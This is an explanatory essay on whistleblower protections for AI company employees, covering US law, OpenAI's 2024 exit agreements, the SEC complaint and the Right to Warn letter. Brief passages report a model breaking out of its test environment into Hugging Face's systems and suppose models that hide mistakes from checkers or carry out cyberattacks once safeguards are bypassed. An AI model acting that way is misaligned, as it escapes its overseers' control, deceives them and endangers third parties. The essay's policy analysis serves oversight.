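# Whistleblower protections for AI employees as an early warning of dangerous AI

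## What whistleblower law protects, and what it left out for AI employees

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at an organisation to someone able to act on it. Whistleblower protection laws forbid retaliation, which means dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or any other harm that an employer inflicts because of the report. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024), the Continental Congress resolved in 1778 that everyone in the service of the states had a duty to inform it of misconduct and fraud by officials. Later statutes often covered one industry at a time, and by 2024 Congress had passed none for the companies that build artificial intelligence.

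Employees of those companies began to object in public that year. One reason to protect them is internal deployment, when a company uses an AI system in its own work before releasing it to the public or without ever doing so. During that time, staff may be the only people who know what the system can do. Protection is more urgent if timelines are short, meaning that AI able to do most human intellectual work will arrive within a few years, because legislators would then have little time to decide what to forbid. Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the people who helped create a model will often be the only ones who know enough to identify its risks.

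### What counts as whistleblowing

*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between reports to the employer, reports to a government body, and disclosures to the public, usually through the press. Leaking means passing confidential material to outsiders without permission. A leak to a newspaper may expose the same danger as a letter to a regulator, but many statutes protect only the letter. Public criticism need not reveal any secrets. For example, a former engineer can call her old employer reckless while relying only on published facts.

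A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields because of its content, its recipient and what the reporter believes. All three must meet the law's requirements, so an employee with a true and alarming story can lose protection by telling it to the wrong person.

Safety information also leaves companies without a worker having to take a risk. A company can be required to report incidents, as airlines report accidents, or it can let an independent outside evaluator test its models or examine its practices. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend both alongside whistleblower protection in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that the state's governor requested. They consider outside evaluators more independent than a company's own staff, with more varied expertise. But evaluators need the company's permission, and many AI companies' terms of service forbid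 the research they would do. Incident reports mostly describe harm after it has happened. Bullock and Arnold noted that, as of mid-2025, the United States had made hardly any of these other channels compulsory.

The usual reason for protecting whistleblowers by law is that fear of punishment can keep employees silent. When Congress debated protection for federal employees in 1989, Senator Carl Levin cited surveys in which 70 per cent of those who knew of fraud, waste or abuse had not reported it. Between 1980 and 1983, the share who blamed fear of reprisal for their silence rose from 20 to 37 per cent. Some forms of retaliation are hard to prove. *whistleblowing 101*, from the House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, lists unjustified bad reviews, ostracism by colleagues and smear campaigns that shut a person out of their field.

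### Five questions for any whistleblower law

American whistleblower laws vary a good deal, as the same office shows in *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*. Most of the differences concern five questions.

1. Whom does the law protect? Employees, nearly always. Contractors, interns, volunteers and job applicants depend on the statute. For AI this matters more than it might elsewhere, since contractors do some of the safety testing.
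2. What may they report? Violations of law, in almost every statute. Some add mismanagement, waste or danger to the public.
3. To whom? Some laws protect reports to a supervisor, a regulator or Congress and stop there. Others extend to the press.
4. How sure must they be? The common standard is a reasonable belief, so a whistleblower who turns out to be mistaken can still keep the protection.
5. What can they recover? Typically their job, back pay and legal fees, if they file in time. The deadline is 30 days under the Occupational Safety and Health Act and three years under the main law for federal employees.

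Whistleblower protection that looks good on paper can work poorly in practice. Aviation workers have had a dedicated statute since 2000, and they file complaints with OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency. Wilson and colleagues describe the case of John Barnett, a whistleblower at the aircraft maker Boeing. OSHA's investigation took nearly four years, and three more passed before he gave his deposition. If short AI timelines are right, a case that long would end after the warning had stopped being useful.

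### American law in 2024

No federal statute protected private-sector workers by default. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal research group, calls the system a patchwork of statutes, court-made doctrine and company policy. The Congressional Research Service, in *Whistleblower Protections Under Federal Law*, had counted at least 18 industry-specific federal statutes with whistleblower provisions by 2012, including ones for aviation, nuclear power, mining, food and railways. Some protect workers broadly, such as the railway statute, which lets a worker report a hazardous condition in good faith even if it breaks no rule. No equivalent statute covered technology companies.

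AI employees could try to use financial whistleblower laws to report safety concerns. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report securities violations and several kinds of fraud at publicly traded companies. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report financial misconduct to market regulators and offers them rewards. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main such regulator, had paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion by mid-2025, according to Bullock and Arnold. To use these laws, an AI employee has to present a safety problem as a deception of investors, in which the company promised certain precautions and did not take them. Wilson and colleagues point out that a company that promised nothing and then built something dangerous would have deceived nobody, so its employees would have nothing to report under these laws. The corporate law firm Sullivan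 & Cromwell likewise describes both acts as generally tied to unlawful activity.

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 already gave broader protection to most civil servants in the executive branch, though not to those in the intelligence agencies. It protects them when they report violations of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if the danger involves nothing illegal. A disclosure to a newspaper also counts, unless a statute specifically prohibits it or an executive order requires secrecy for defence or foreign affairs.

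The later AI bills borrow the phrase "substantial and specific danger", so the way tribunals read it matters. They decide whether a danger is specific by how likely the harm is and when it may come, and whether it is substantial by how severe the consequences would be. The whistleblower's belief must be one that a disinterested observer with the same facts could reasonably reach, and a disagreement about policy does not qualify. An AI safety researcher with a test result would probably meet this standard, but a colleague with a general fear that some future model will escape human control probably would not, however grave the outcome.

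The danger standard also covers some private employees, because a separate law protects employees of federal contractors and grantees who report such a danger. *Federal Contractor and Grantee Whistleblowing*, from the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, lists members of Congress and inspectors general among the permitted recipients. Most of the disclosures protected by that law concern misuse of the contract or grant, but the law does not require the danger to be connected to either. In the U.S. Code, the parallel law for defence and space contractors also lists danger as a separate item. These laws might therefore cover employees of an AI company that sells to the government. That is a weak basis for an employee's decision to speak, since the protection depends on the employer's business with the government rather than on the danger.

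Most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, so the state's law was the most relevant one for most of their employees. California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) applies to both private and public employers. It protects employees who report to a government or law enforcement agency, to a supervisor, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It also protects employees whom the company suspects of being about to report, and those who refuse to take part in an illegal act. An employer that violates it may have to pay the employee up to $10,000 per violation, in addition to other remedies. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the California Labor Code requires the employer to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

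These protections apply only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. An employee who reports only a danger is not protected, whether they tell their own manager or write to the authorities.

Protections in other states differed somewhat. New York's labour law protected reports of serious dangers to the public. Wilson and colleagues count 44 states where courts recognise a public-policy exception to an employer's freedom to dismiss. LawAI thinks that whistleblowing in the interest of public safety often qualifies for this exception. Wilson and colleagues are more pessimistic, because courts have required the worker to identify a specific statutory violation. Either way, an employee deciding whether to speak can hardly know if she is protected.

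### An engineer with nothing illegal to report

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco tests a model that her company has not released. She finds that she can easily bypass its safeguards and that it will then plan and carry out cyberattacks capable of crippling a power grid. Her managers read the result and keep using the model for the company's own research. She believes this is dangerous, but no law forbids the company from building or using the model.

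If she writes to a state agency and the company dismisses her, section 1102.5 does not protect her, because she has no violation to report. The Whistleblower Protection Act does not apply, since she is not a civil servant. If the company has told investors nothing about such tests, the finance laws probably won't protect her either. She might have protection if a court finds that her dismissal offended public policy, or if the company holds a federal contract, but neither is certain.

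Bullock and Arnold consider a similar case in which the company also releases the model and misdescribes its test results to the public. Even then, they are unsure whether the company has broken the law. Some American criminal offences are so broad that a resourceful prosecutor might win a conviction after a disaster. But before a disaster, when a warning could still help, the legality of the company's conduct is too uncertain for an employee to risk her job. Bommasani and colleagues observe that a company can also break its own published safety policy without breaking any law.

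In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) cite an incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They write that it is unclear whether any whistleblower law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and told a government body.

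The old rule's test of illegality has some merit. It gives employers and employees a fairly firm line, and it keeps courts from having to judge how risky a technology is. It works well in industries where legislators have had decades to outlaw known hazards. They had barely begun to do so in AI, so a rule that looked neutral between industries protected AI employees far less.

### Contracts, trade secrets and shares

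Employees also sign two kinds of contract that are easy to confuse. In a non-disclosure agreement, they promise not to reveal the company's confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticising the company, even if the criticism reveals nothing secret. The non-disclosure agreement would cover the engineer's test results. If she wrote an article calling the company careless and relied entirely on its own press releases, she would breach only the non-disparagement agreement.

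American law generally lets adults sign away their rights. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but LawAI stresses that an agreement can deter people even when a court would probably reject it. Few employees want to test an agreement in court. In an anonymous survey quoted by Wilson and colleagues, one AI worker knew of no government channel for whistleblowers and believed that using one would have breached the confidentiality agreements. Section 1102.5 forbids any company "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents reports of legal violations. LawAI doubts that the same wording in SB 53, a later California bill, would cover a non-disclosure agreement with a single employee.

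Companies still have good reasons for secrecy. LawAI notes that if the law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a rival could obtain its algorithms by hiring someone who knew them, and companies would have less reason to fund research. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it. Wilson and colleagues reply that a finding of serious risk need not contain a trade secret, that few whistleblowers are known to have revealed one, and that a confidential report to the government gives competitors nothing. The last argument is the strongest, provided the agency receiving the report can keep it secure.

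Federal law already goes some way in that direction. Since 2016 a provision in the U.S. Code, *Exceptions to prohibitions* (2018), has given immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. The disclosure must be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law", so the provision does not cover the engineer either. The immunity removes liability under trade-secret law, but it does not stop an employer from dismissing the person who made the disclosure. Section 1102.5 does not prevent that dismissal either, because it exempts an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets.

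The way the industry pays its employees adds to the financial risk of speaking out. The *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) from AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the industry, lists heavy reliance on equity among the features that existing statutes fit poorly. A long-serving researcher's vested equity, meaning the shares she has already earned, can be worth far more than a year's salary, and she can lose it through a clawback, in which the company takes back or cancels pay or equity. Remedies such as reinstatement and back pay suit a worker who has lost a job, but they do much less for someone who has already resigned and whose savings are mainly stock in the company she wants to warn about, as OpenAI's departing employees found in 2024.

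## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

In May 2024 OpenAI was worth about $80 billion, and equity often made up most of its employees' expected earnings. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing their vested equity. Few outsiders knew this until the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox.

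### How the agreements worked

OpenAI was private, so its employees could not sell their vested equity on the stock market. They held units that a separate holding company administered, and could sell them only when OpenAI arranged a tender offer, an occasional sale open to current and former staff. According to Vox, OpenAI kept the details of these sales secret. A former employee who had moved to the AI evaluator METR recalled in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI also did not allow gifts of equity to charity or to a colleague.

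The threat to vested equity came from the holding company's incorporation documents, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed on 10 April 2023. Under them, a former employee who did not sign a "general release" within 60 days lost her vested equity. The company could also reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company", and choose who took part in tender offers.

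When someone left, OpenAI sent a separation letter that repeated the condition. To keep any vested units, the employee was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, signed the letter that Vox published.

A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue over one's employment, but OpenAI's version also restricted speech. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* quotes clauses in which the employee agreed, with no end date, not to make disparaging statements about OpenAI to any third party in a way likely to harm its reputation. She also agreed to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever", so she could not explain why she was keeping quiet. If she broke either promise, she owed the company for all the damage it suffered, with no upper limit.

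Another clause forbade interference with OpenAI's relationships with staff, suppliers and investors. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* first interpreted this as a ban on anything that might make the company less valuable, which could have included supporting regulation. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that the clause was only meant to stop people from taking business relationships away from the company. Hilton's reading fits the wording better, since the clause concerns particular relationships, but the ban on disparagement was broad enough to restrict criticism without it.

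A contract generally requires each side to give the other something of value, called consideration. Employers who want a promise of silence usually pay extra severance for it. OpenAI instead let departing employees keep equity that had already vested. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

The company also pressed people to decide quickly. In two cases that Vox examined, the exit documents expired after seven days, although the separation letter allowed 60. When one employee asked for two more weeks to review them, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing could affect the equity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who analysed the documents in *OpenAI Fallout* (2024), says the company always granted more time when people insisted. A lawyer who writes such agreements for employers told him that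 anyone receiving equity should expect a non-disparagement clause, and that people who signed without legal advice had themselves to blame. But the lawyer considered seven days unacceptable and did not think a release of claims should become a secret lifelong ban on criticism.

One employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him he would be ineligible for future tender offers. He would have kept equity worth a great deal on paper but had no way to sell it.

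### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and had quit by 18 April 2024. *OpenAI Exodus*, an earlier post by Mowshowitz, says Kokotajlo had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's term for AI systems generally smarter than humans. Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement.

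TIME's profile *Daniel Kokotajlo* put the equity at stake at about $2 million. Kokotajlo found it hard to value, but guessed that it was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He gave that figure in *simeon_c's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion in which the user simeon_c had suggested that charitable funders reimburse him. He explained that he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, although he did not yet know what he would want to say and was unsure whether the sacrifice was worth it. Another participant proposed paying for a lawsuit instead, arguing that a court would probably reject the threat to vested equity and that such a ruling would help every former employee.

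Kokotajlo's refusal preserved only part of his freedom to speak, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still applied after he left.

Kokotajlo appears to have kept his equity. simeon_c later wrote that Piper's reporting had pushed OpenAI to give it back, whereas OpenAI maintains that it never cancelled anyone's equity. The two accounts may be compatible. If Kokotajlo left in mid-April and had 60 days to sign, the deadline had not passed when OpenAI changed its policy in May.

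*Non-Disparagement Canaries* estimates that more than 500 people may have signed the agreement, but it also names several former employees who had not, some of whom may never have received it. Mowshowitz's claim that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed is therefore too strong.

### The reports of May 2024

On Friday 17 May, Piper (2024) published her first report, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. It described an agreement she had seen, including its lifelong ban on criticism and its ban on acknowledging that the agreement existed.

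Altman responded on X the next day that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so even if a person refused to sign. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He said that the company had been correcting the paperwork for about a month, and that worried former employees could contact him. Kwon wrote in a message to staff, which leaked to Vox, that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. He took the blame for the delay.

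On 22 May Vox published the second report, along with the documents and the executives' signatures. That evening OpenAI promised in a fuller statement to Vox that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from them, unless the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. The exception matters for senior people, who are more likely to have negotiated a mutual agreement. In a memo to former employees, which a commenter on *OpenAI Fallout* quotes from CNBC, OpenAI said it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not the person had signed.

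This went much further than Altman's first apology, but it left several doubts. Some former employees received an email saying that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Others were released from the non-disparagement clause, with no mention of the secrecy clause. One of them asked the company for permission before telling anyone that the agreement had existed. The former employee at METR pointed out that the original contract could only be changed in writing with both parties' signatures, so an email might not be enough to change it. When it was published, *Non-Disparagement Canaries* had found only five people who had publicly confirmed their release, though others may not have announced theirs.

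OpenAI also kept its power over tender offers. When Vox asked whether it would use that power against former staff, a spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". Mowshowitz objected that the spokesperson had not said whether this was also true regardless of what people had signed or whether they stayed on good terms with the company.

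### What the executives knew

No one has produced a case of OpenAI cancelling vested equity because a person refused to sign, so Altman's statement on that point stands. The company's threat to exclude a former employee from tender offers is consistent with his statement, because the former employee would still have kept his units.

Altman's statement that he did not know is harder to reconcile with the documents. All three signatures on the signature page of the incorporation documents are his. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release itself, and Mowshowitz points out that Lightcap's signature is on exit papers dated as late as 29 April 2024. By its own account, OpenAI had already noticed the problem by then, either in mid-April, as Kwon's message implies, or in February, the date Mowshowitz attributes to the company. Mowshowitz concludes that the executives' claims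 of ignorance look like lies. He also cites the argument that Altman could not have believed so many people were giving up their right to criticise the company in return for nothing.

The signatures do not prove that Altman or Kwon knew about the threat to equity. Chief executives sign long documents drafted by lawyers, and Altman may not have read the clauses or may have forgotten them. Even if he knew the company could cancel equity, he may not have known that staff were using that power to get signatures. The evidence against Kwon is stronger because the letter he signed stated the threat in a single plain sentence, though he too may have approved a template without reading it closely. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have entered the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge, and the company did not answer directly. It is also not publicly known who decided to threaten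 a former employee with exclusion from tender offers.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

One or more anonymous whistleblowers then filed a complaint with the SEC about the agreements, and on 1 July 2024 their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, wrote to SEC chair Gary Gensler to ask for an investigation. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) made the letter public on 13 July.

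The complaint relied on an SEC rule, 21F-17(a), that forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the agency about a possible violation of securities law. Because the rule covers "any person", it applies to private companies too. Kohn's firm listed four alleged violations in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

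- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
- They had to keep secret the agreements that contained these violations.
- They had to give up the financial rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

The firm asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper contract, and make it inform all past and current employees of their right to report. It wanted these penalties even though OpenAI was already changing its documents. The SEC had set a precedent in 2015, when it sanctioned the engineering company KBR over a similar restriction even though KBR had agreed to correct it.

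Even a complete victory would have helped only with reports of securities violations, which leave out many safety concerns.

Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa who has long opposed restrictive non-disclosure agreements, took up the matter in Congress. His staff asked OpenAI for records twice in July. In a letter to Altman on 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked whether the company had removed the restrictive provisions and requested copies of the new agreements. He also asked how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, whether OpenAI had allowed it, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. He set a deadline of 15 August, but no reply from OpenAI appears to be public. Grassley later introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, and his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites AI companies'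 alleged use of such agreements as a reason for it.

The outcome of the complaint is also unknown. An SEC spokesperson told Law360 (*SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs*) that the agency does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists. No enforcement action against OpenAI over the agreements is publicly known. This does not show that the agreements were lawful, because the agency may have investigated them and closed the matter without an announcement. The SEC has continued to enforce the rule against other companies. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) describes a fine against the retailer Foot Locker, whose separation agreements made departing senior staff waive whistleblower rewards, as the whistleblowers had accused OpenAI of doing.

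### How an unused threat can keep people silent

OpenAI's main defence was that it never took anyone's equity. But if nearly everyone signs and then stays quiet, the company has almost no reason to cancel any equity, so the absence of clawbacks is weak evidence about whether the threat worked.

Suppose a former employee holds units worth $2 million and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance the company will cancel them if she criticises it. Speaking then has an expected cost of $100,000, and she gains little from it personally. If the units are most of her savings, she may be unwilling to take even a smaller risk. A promise from the company not to cancel the units lowers her estimate of the risk, but she could still lose them until she has sold them all, and the company decides when she can sell. Former employees told Vox they were still nervous after the apologies because the incorporation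 documents gave OpenAI so many other ways to retaliate.

Secrecy made the effect stronger. Someone deciding whether to speak could not easily find out what had happened to others who did, and outsiders could mistake the silence of hundreds of former employees for a lack of complaints. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* raised particular concern about people who had gone on to evaluate or regulate AI, since the public relied on their judgement of OpenAI without knowing what they might have signed. It proposed that everyone who was free to speak announce it, which would make the silence of the others more informative.

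Some former employees doubted that the agreements had changed much. The former employee at METR had signed, but did not remember worrying about financial penalties and had assumed that reasonable, factual criticism was allowed. Later legal advice was that a court probably would not enforce the agreement. This person thought other pressures discouraged criticism more, including ordinary confidentiality agreements, the companies' ability to make life harder for friends who still worked there, and researchers' wish to seem neutral. Another commenter argued that people in AI policy already avoid criticising individual companies so as not to look partisan.

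These accounts are useful evidence, but they come from people who felt able to comment in public, and the former employee at METR had sold all their OpenAI equity the year before. People still afraid of losing theirs would have been less likely to comment. The comments still show that non-disparagement agreements were probably not the main obstacle to a warning about a dangerous model. A reader of *OpenAI Fallout* remarked that even Kokotajlo had revealed little about safety that the world needed to know, and that most criticism of OpenAI concerned the agreements themselves. Kokotajlo's confidentiality obligations may be part of the reason. OpenAI's concessions in May let former employees give their opinion of the company, but most of what they had learned inside it remained confidential. In June, a group of current and former AI employees published a letter asking for a way to report such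 information.

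## What the 2024 right-to-warn letter asked for

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) asked the leading AI companies to let their employees warn outsiders about dangerous technology. The open letter was dated 4 June, less than three weeks after Vox's first report. Of its 13 signatories, 11 were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. Six of the OpenAI signatories withheld their names, including all four who were still at the company, so Nanda was the only current employee of an AI company to sign openly.

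The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Bengio and Hinton had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and Russell had co-written a standard textbook on AI.

### Why the signatories turned to employees

The signatories began with risks that the companies had acknowledged, from deeper inequality and misinformation to the loss of control over AI systems and human extinction. The companies know a great deal that the public does not about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how likely various harms are. In 2024 they had only weak obligations to share any of this with governments, and none to share it with anyone else. The signatories did not expect the companies to volunteer it, because oversight could cost them money. The signatories also doubted that special corporate structures, such as the nonprofit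 board that then controlled OpenAI, could change this.

The signatories argued that employees would be among the few people able to hold the companies to account until governments could oversee them effectively. But confidentiality agreements allowed employees to raise concerns only with the company, which might be the one failing to act. Whistleblower laws offered little help because they mostly covered illegal conduct.

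The conclusion depends on there being no effective oversight. If inspectors could test unreleased models and read internal safety reports, warnings from employees would matter less, though inspectors might still need someone to tell them where to look.

There is also some tension in asking companies for voluntary promises after arguing that they cannot be trusted to share information voluntarily. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, partly answers this in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, which describes the four principles as a direction for both laws and company policies. He thinks employees and the public should be able to tell whether a company is broadly following them.

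### The four principles

Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or retaliate against such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit". "Hindering" covers excluding a critic from share sales as well as cancelling equity, and Saunders complained that OpenAI had still not ruled out such exclusion. He also said that the first principle concerns only public information and personal opinion, so a company could accept it without giving up any secrets.

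The second principle is that companies should provide a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Verifiable anonymity means that employees can check for themselves that nobody can trace a report. Saunders wants the report to reach all the recipients at once, so that nobody inside the company can hold it back. In his example, it goes to every board member, to a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission if the matter is within its remit, and to a technical expert at a government body without regulatory powers.

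The independent organisation would have to protect the company's secrets, but it could announce that it had received several confidential concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on some issue. Even with a well-designed channel, if only four people ran a test, their manager can probably guess who reported the result.

In the third principle, the signatories ask companies to support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise concerns about risk with the public as well as with the other recipients, provided they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property. Confidentiality agreements often treat confidential information and trade secrets alike, but Saunders distinguishes them. He defines confidential information as anything about the company that is not public. Trade secrets and intellectual property are the part of it that explains how the company's systems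 work and would let a competitor reproduce them.

If managers say in meetings that they do not care whether their AI makes fair decisions, the third principle would let an employee repeat those remarks in public. The remarks are confidential, but they reveal nothing about how the technology works. Saunders defines a trade secret more narrowly than American law does. The law can cover any information that has economic value because it is secret, and a company might argue that bad test results qualify.

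Saunders also thinks a culture of open criticism requires more than not firing critics. He imagines a company that encourages staff to post every month about its safety progress, including the problems, but quietly reprimands anyone who posts something negative. Staff would then post only good news, and readers would have no reason to believe it.

Under the fourth principle, which goes furthest, a company would not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risk "after other processes have failed". In return, the signatories accept that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily and should first use the company's anonymous process if it has an adequate one. If it doesn't, employees would remain free to go to the public.

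Together with Saunders's definitions, the principles produce roughly the following rules.

| Information about a risk | To the board, regulators or the independent organisation | To the public |
|---|---|---|
| Published facts and personal opinions | Allowed | Allowed |
| Confidential information that is not a trade secret | Allowed | Allowed by the third principle, though the fourth expects employees to try an adequate anonymous process first |
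| Trade secrets that bear on the risk | Allowed, in confidence | Allowed only when other processes have failed or do not exist, and only as far as necessary |

The middle row is ambiguous because the third principle does not require an employee to report internally before speaking publicly, but the fourth appears to require it for every concern once an adequate process exists. Saunders's commentary suggests that the requirement matters mainly for trade secrets. A company drafting a policy from the letter could easily choose the stricter reading.

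### A leaked safety memo

Suppose a researcher has a six-page memo. The first five pages describe tests in which a new model hid its mistakes from the people checking it, and record the managers' decision to keep using the model in the company's own research. The last page explains how the company trained the model, in enough detail for a competitor to copy the method. By Saunders's definitions, all six pages are confidential, but only the last contains a trade secret.

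If the company has an adequate anonymous process, the researcher can send the whole memo through it, because the training method bears on her concern. The fourth principle does not protect her if she ignores that process and posts the memo online. Saunders gives a similar example of misuse, in which an employee doesn't try the existing process and posts a rant on Twitter that includes intellectual property.

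If the researcher uses the process and gets no response, she could follow Saunders's example of a justified disclosure. In it, company policy allows 30 days for a response, none arrives, and the employee talks to a reporter while sharing as little confidential information as possible. The researcher could share the first five pages but would have to withhold the sixth unless the warning made no sense without it. That might happen if the managers insisted they had fixed the fault and only the training method showed they had not. The fourth principle would then seem to cover disclosing the trade secret too. But the signatories do not say who would decide whether publishing it was necessary, and she might find out only after publishing it.

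The outcome is less clear if the company replies after 20 days that the right people have read her memo and disagree with her. The letter does not define failure. Saunders writes that employees should never need to go public if the other processes are "fair and responsive", which suggests that a prompt and honest refusal does not count as failure. This is probably the most common situation, since a company can nearly always reply.

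The independent organisation could help show whether the process had failed. The researcher would have a good argument that it had if the organisation's experts shared her concern and the company still did nothing, but a weak one if they agreed with the company. Without such an organisation, the employer runs the process that handles its own dispute with the employee.

### Objections to the letter

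A company could reasonably object that "risk-related" is too vague. Saunders defines a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it in the future, which covers almost any criticism of an AI product. He excludes some things, such as an employee's complaints about her manager, and admits that anyone applying the principles would have to work out the details. The vagueness matters little in the first principle, because even an overly broad right to express opinions doesn't let employees reveal secrets, but it is a serious defect in the fourth, where the same phrase determines who may publish confidential information. A narrower category for that principle, such as severe danger to the public, would have been easier to defend.

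Employees may also be wrong. A researcher who sees one alarming test may not know that another team has already dealt with the problem. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) says that judging a safety concern often takes a lot of context and that staff are usually best off raising it in ordinary discussions. The second principle reduces the danger by sending concerns to people with relevant expertise before the concerns become public. But unlike most whistleblower laws and OpenAI's policy, the four principles do not require employees to have a reasonable belief in what they report. The signatories could have added this condition with little downside. False alarms would still happen, and if they were frequent, regulators might begin to ignore warnings.

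OpenAI responded to the letter by pointing to its tipline as an existing way for employees to report concerns internally, according to Dataconomy's *Another day another AI warning that authorities won't care* (2024). OpenAI (2026) dates its anonymous Integrity Line to April 2024, so the hotline existed when the letter appeared. Saunders objects to such hotlines because of who may receive the reports. His example of a bad one is a phone line to a single board member who can identify the caller and may want to keep an embarrassing problem quiet.

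Experience in finance gives some support to his view. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that 75 per cent of successful whistleblowers at the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021 had first reported internally, and that people who began internally account for 95 per cent of the retaliation cases the agency has documented. Most people start with their employer, and managers can hardly punish reports they haven't heard about, so the second figure does not mean that internal reports usually lead to retaliation. It does show why a channel that ends inside the company may not reassure employees. The Supreme Court has also held that Dodd-Frank's protection from retaliation does not cover people who report only internally.

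The companies' most serious objection concerns trade secrets. The Information reported in 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections because the laws could expose such secrets. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, which generally favours whistleblowers, accepts that executives are right to fear that staff could release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. OpenAI adds a national-security argument. A company cannot recall a training method once it is public, and a foreign state might use it with fewer precautions than the company did. The disclosure could then increase the danger that the employee wanted to prevent.

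This objection mostly doesn't apply to the first three principles, because they keep trade secrets from the public. It applies more to the fourth, which would sometimes excuse publishing a trade secret. The signatories reply that companies control this risk themselves, because nobody has a reason to go public if the confidential process works. That gives companies a good incentive to build a working process, but it doesn't help if a single employee wrongly concludes that the process has failed.

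### How the companies answered in 2024

OpenAI told Android Authority (2024) that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and would keep talking to governments and civil society. It did not say whether it accepted any of the four principles. Dataconomy also reports that the company said it did not release new technology until appropriate safeguards were in place. This assurance did not address the concerns of an employee worried about a model that the company was using internally and had not released.

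Anthropic and Google did not immediately reply to requests for comment, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI, Anthropic & Google DeepMind employees warn about AI risks*. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, reports that Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, two months after OpenAI made a similar promise.

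In October 2024 OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. The three-page document focused on misconduct, meaning suspected violations of the law or company rules. Transformer notes that reports went through OpenAI's legal team, which would also defend the company if a report led to a dispute.

### The campaign to publish the policies

AIWI, the whistleblower support group, began a campaign in July 2025 to make the other companies publish their policies. More than 35 people and organisations signed its appeal. The campaign covered six companies, five of which had disclosed that they had a policy but had not published it: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI.

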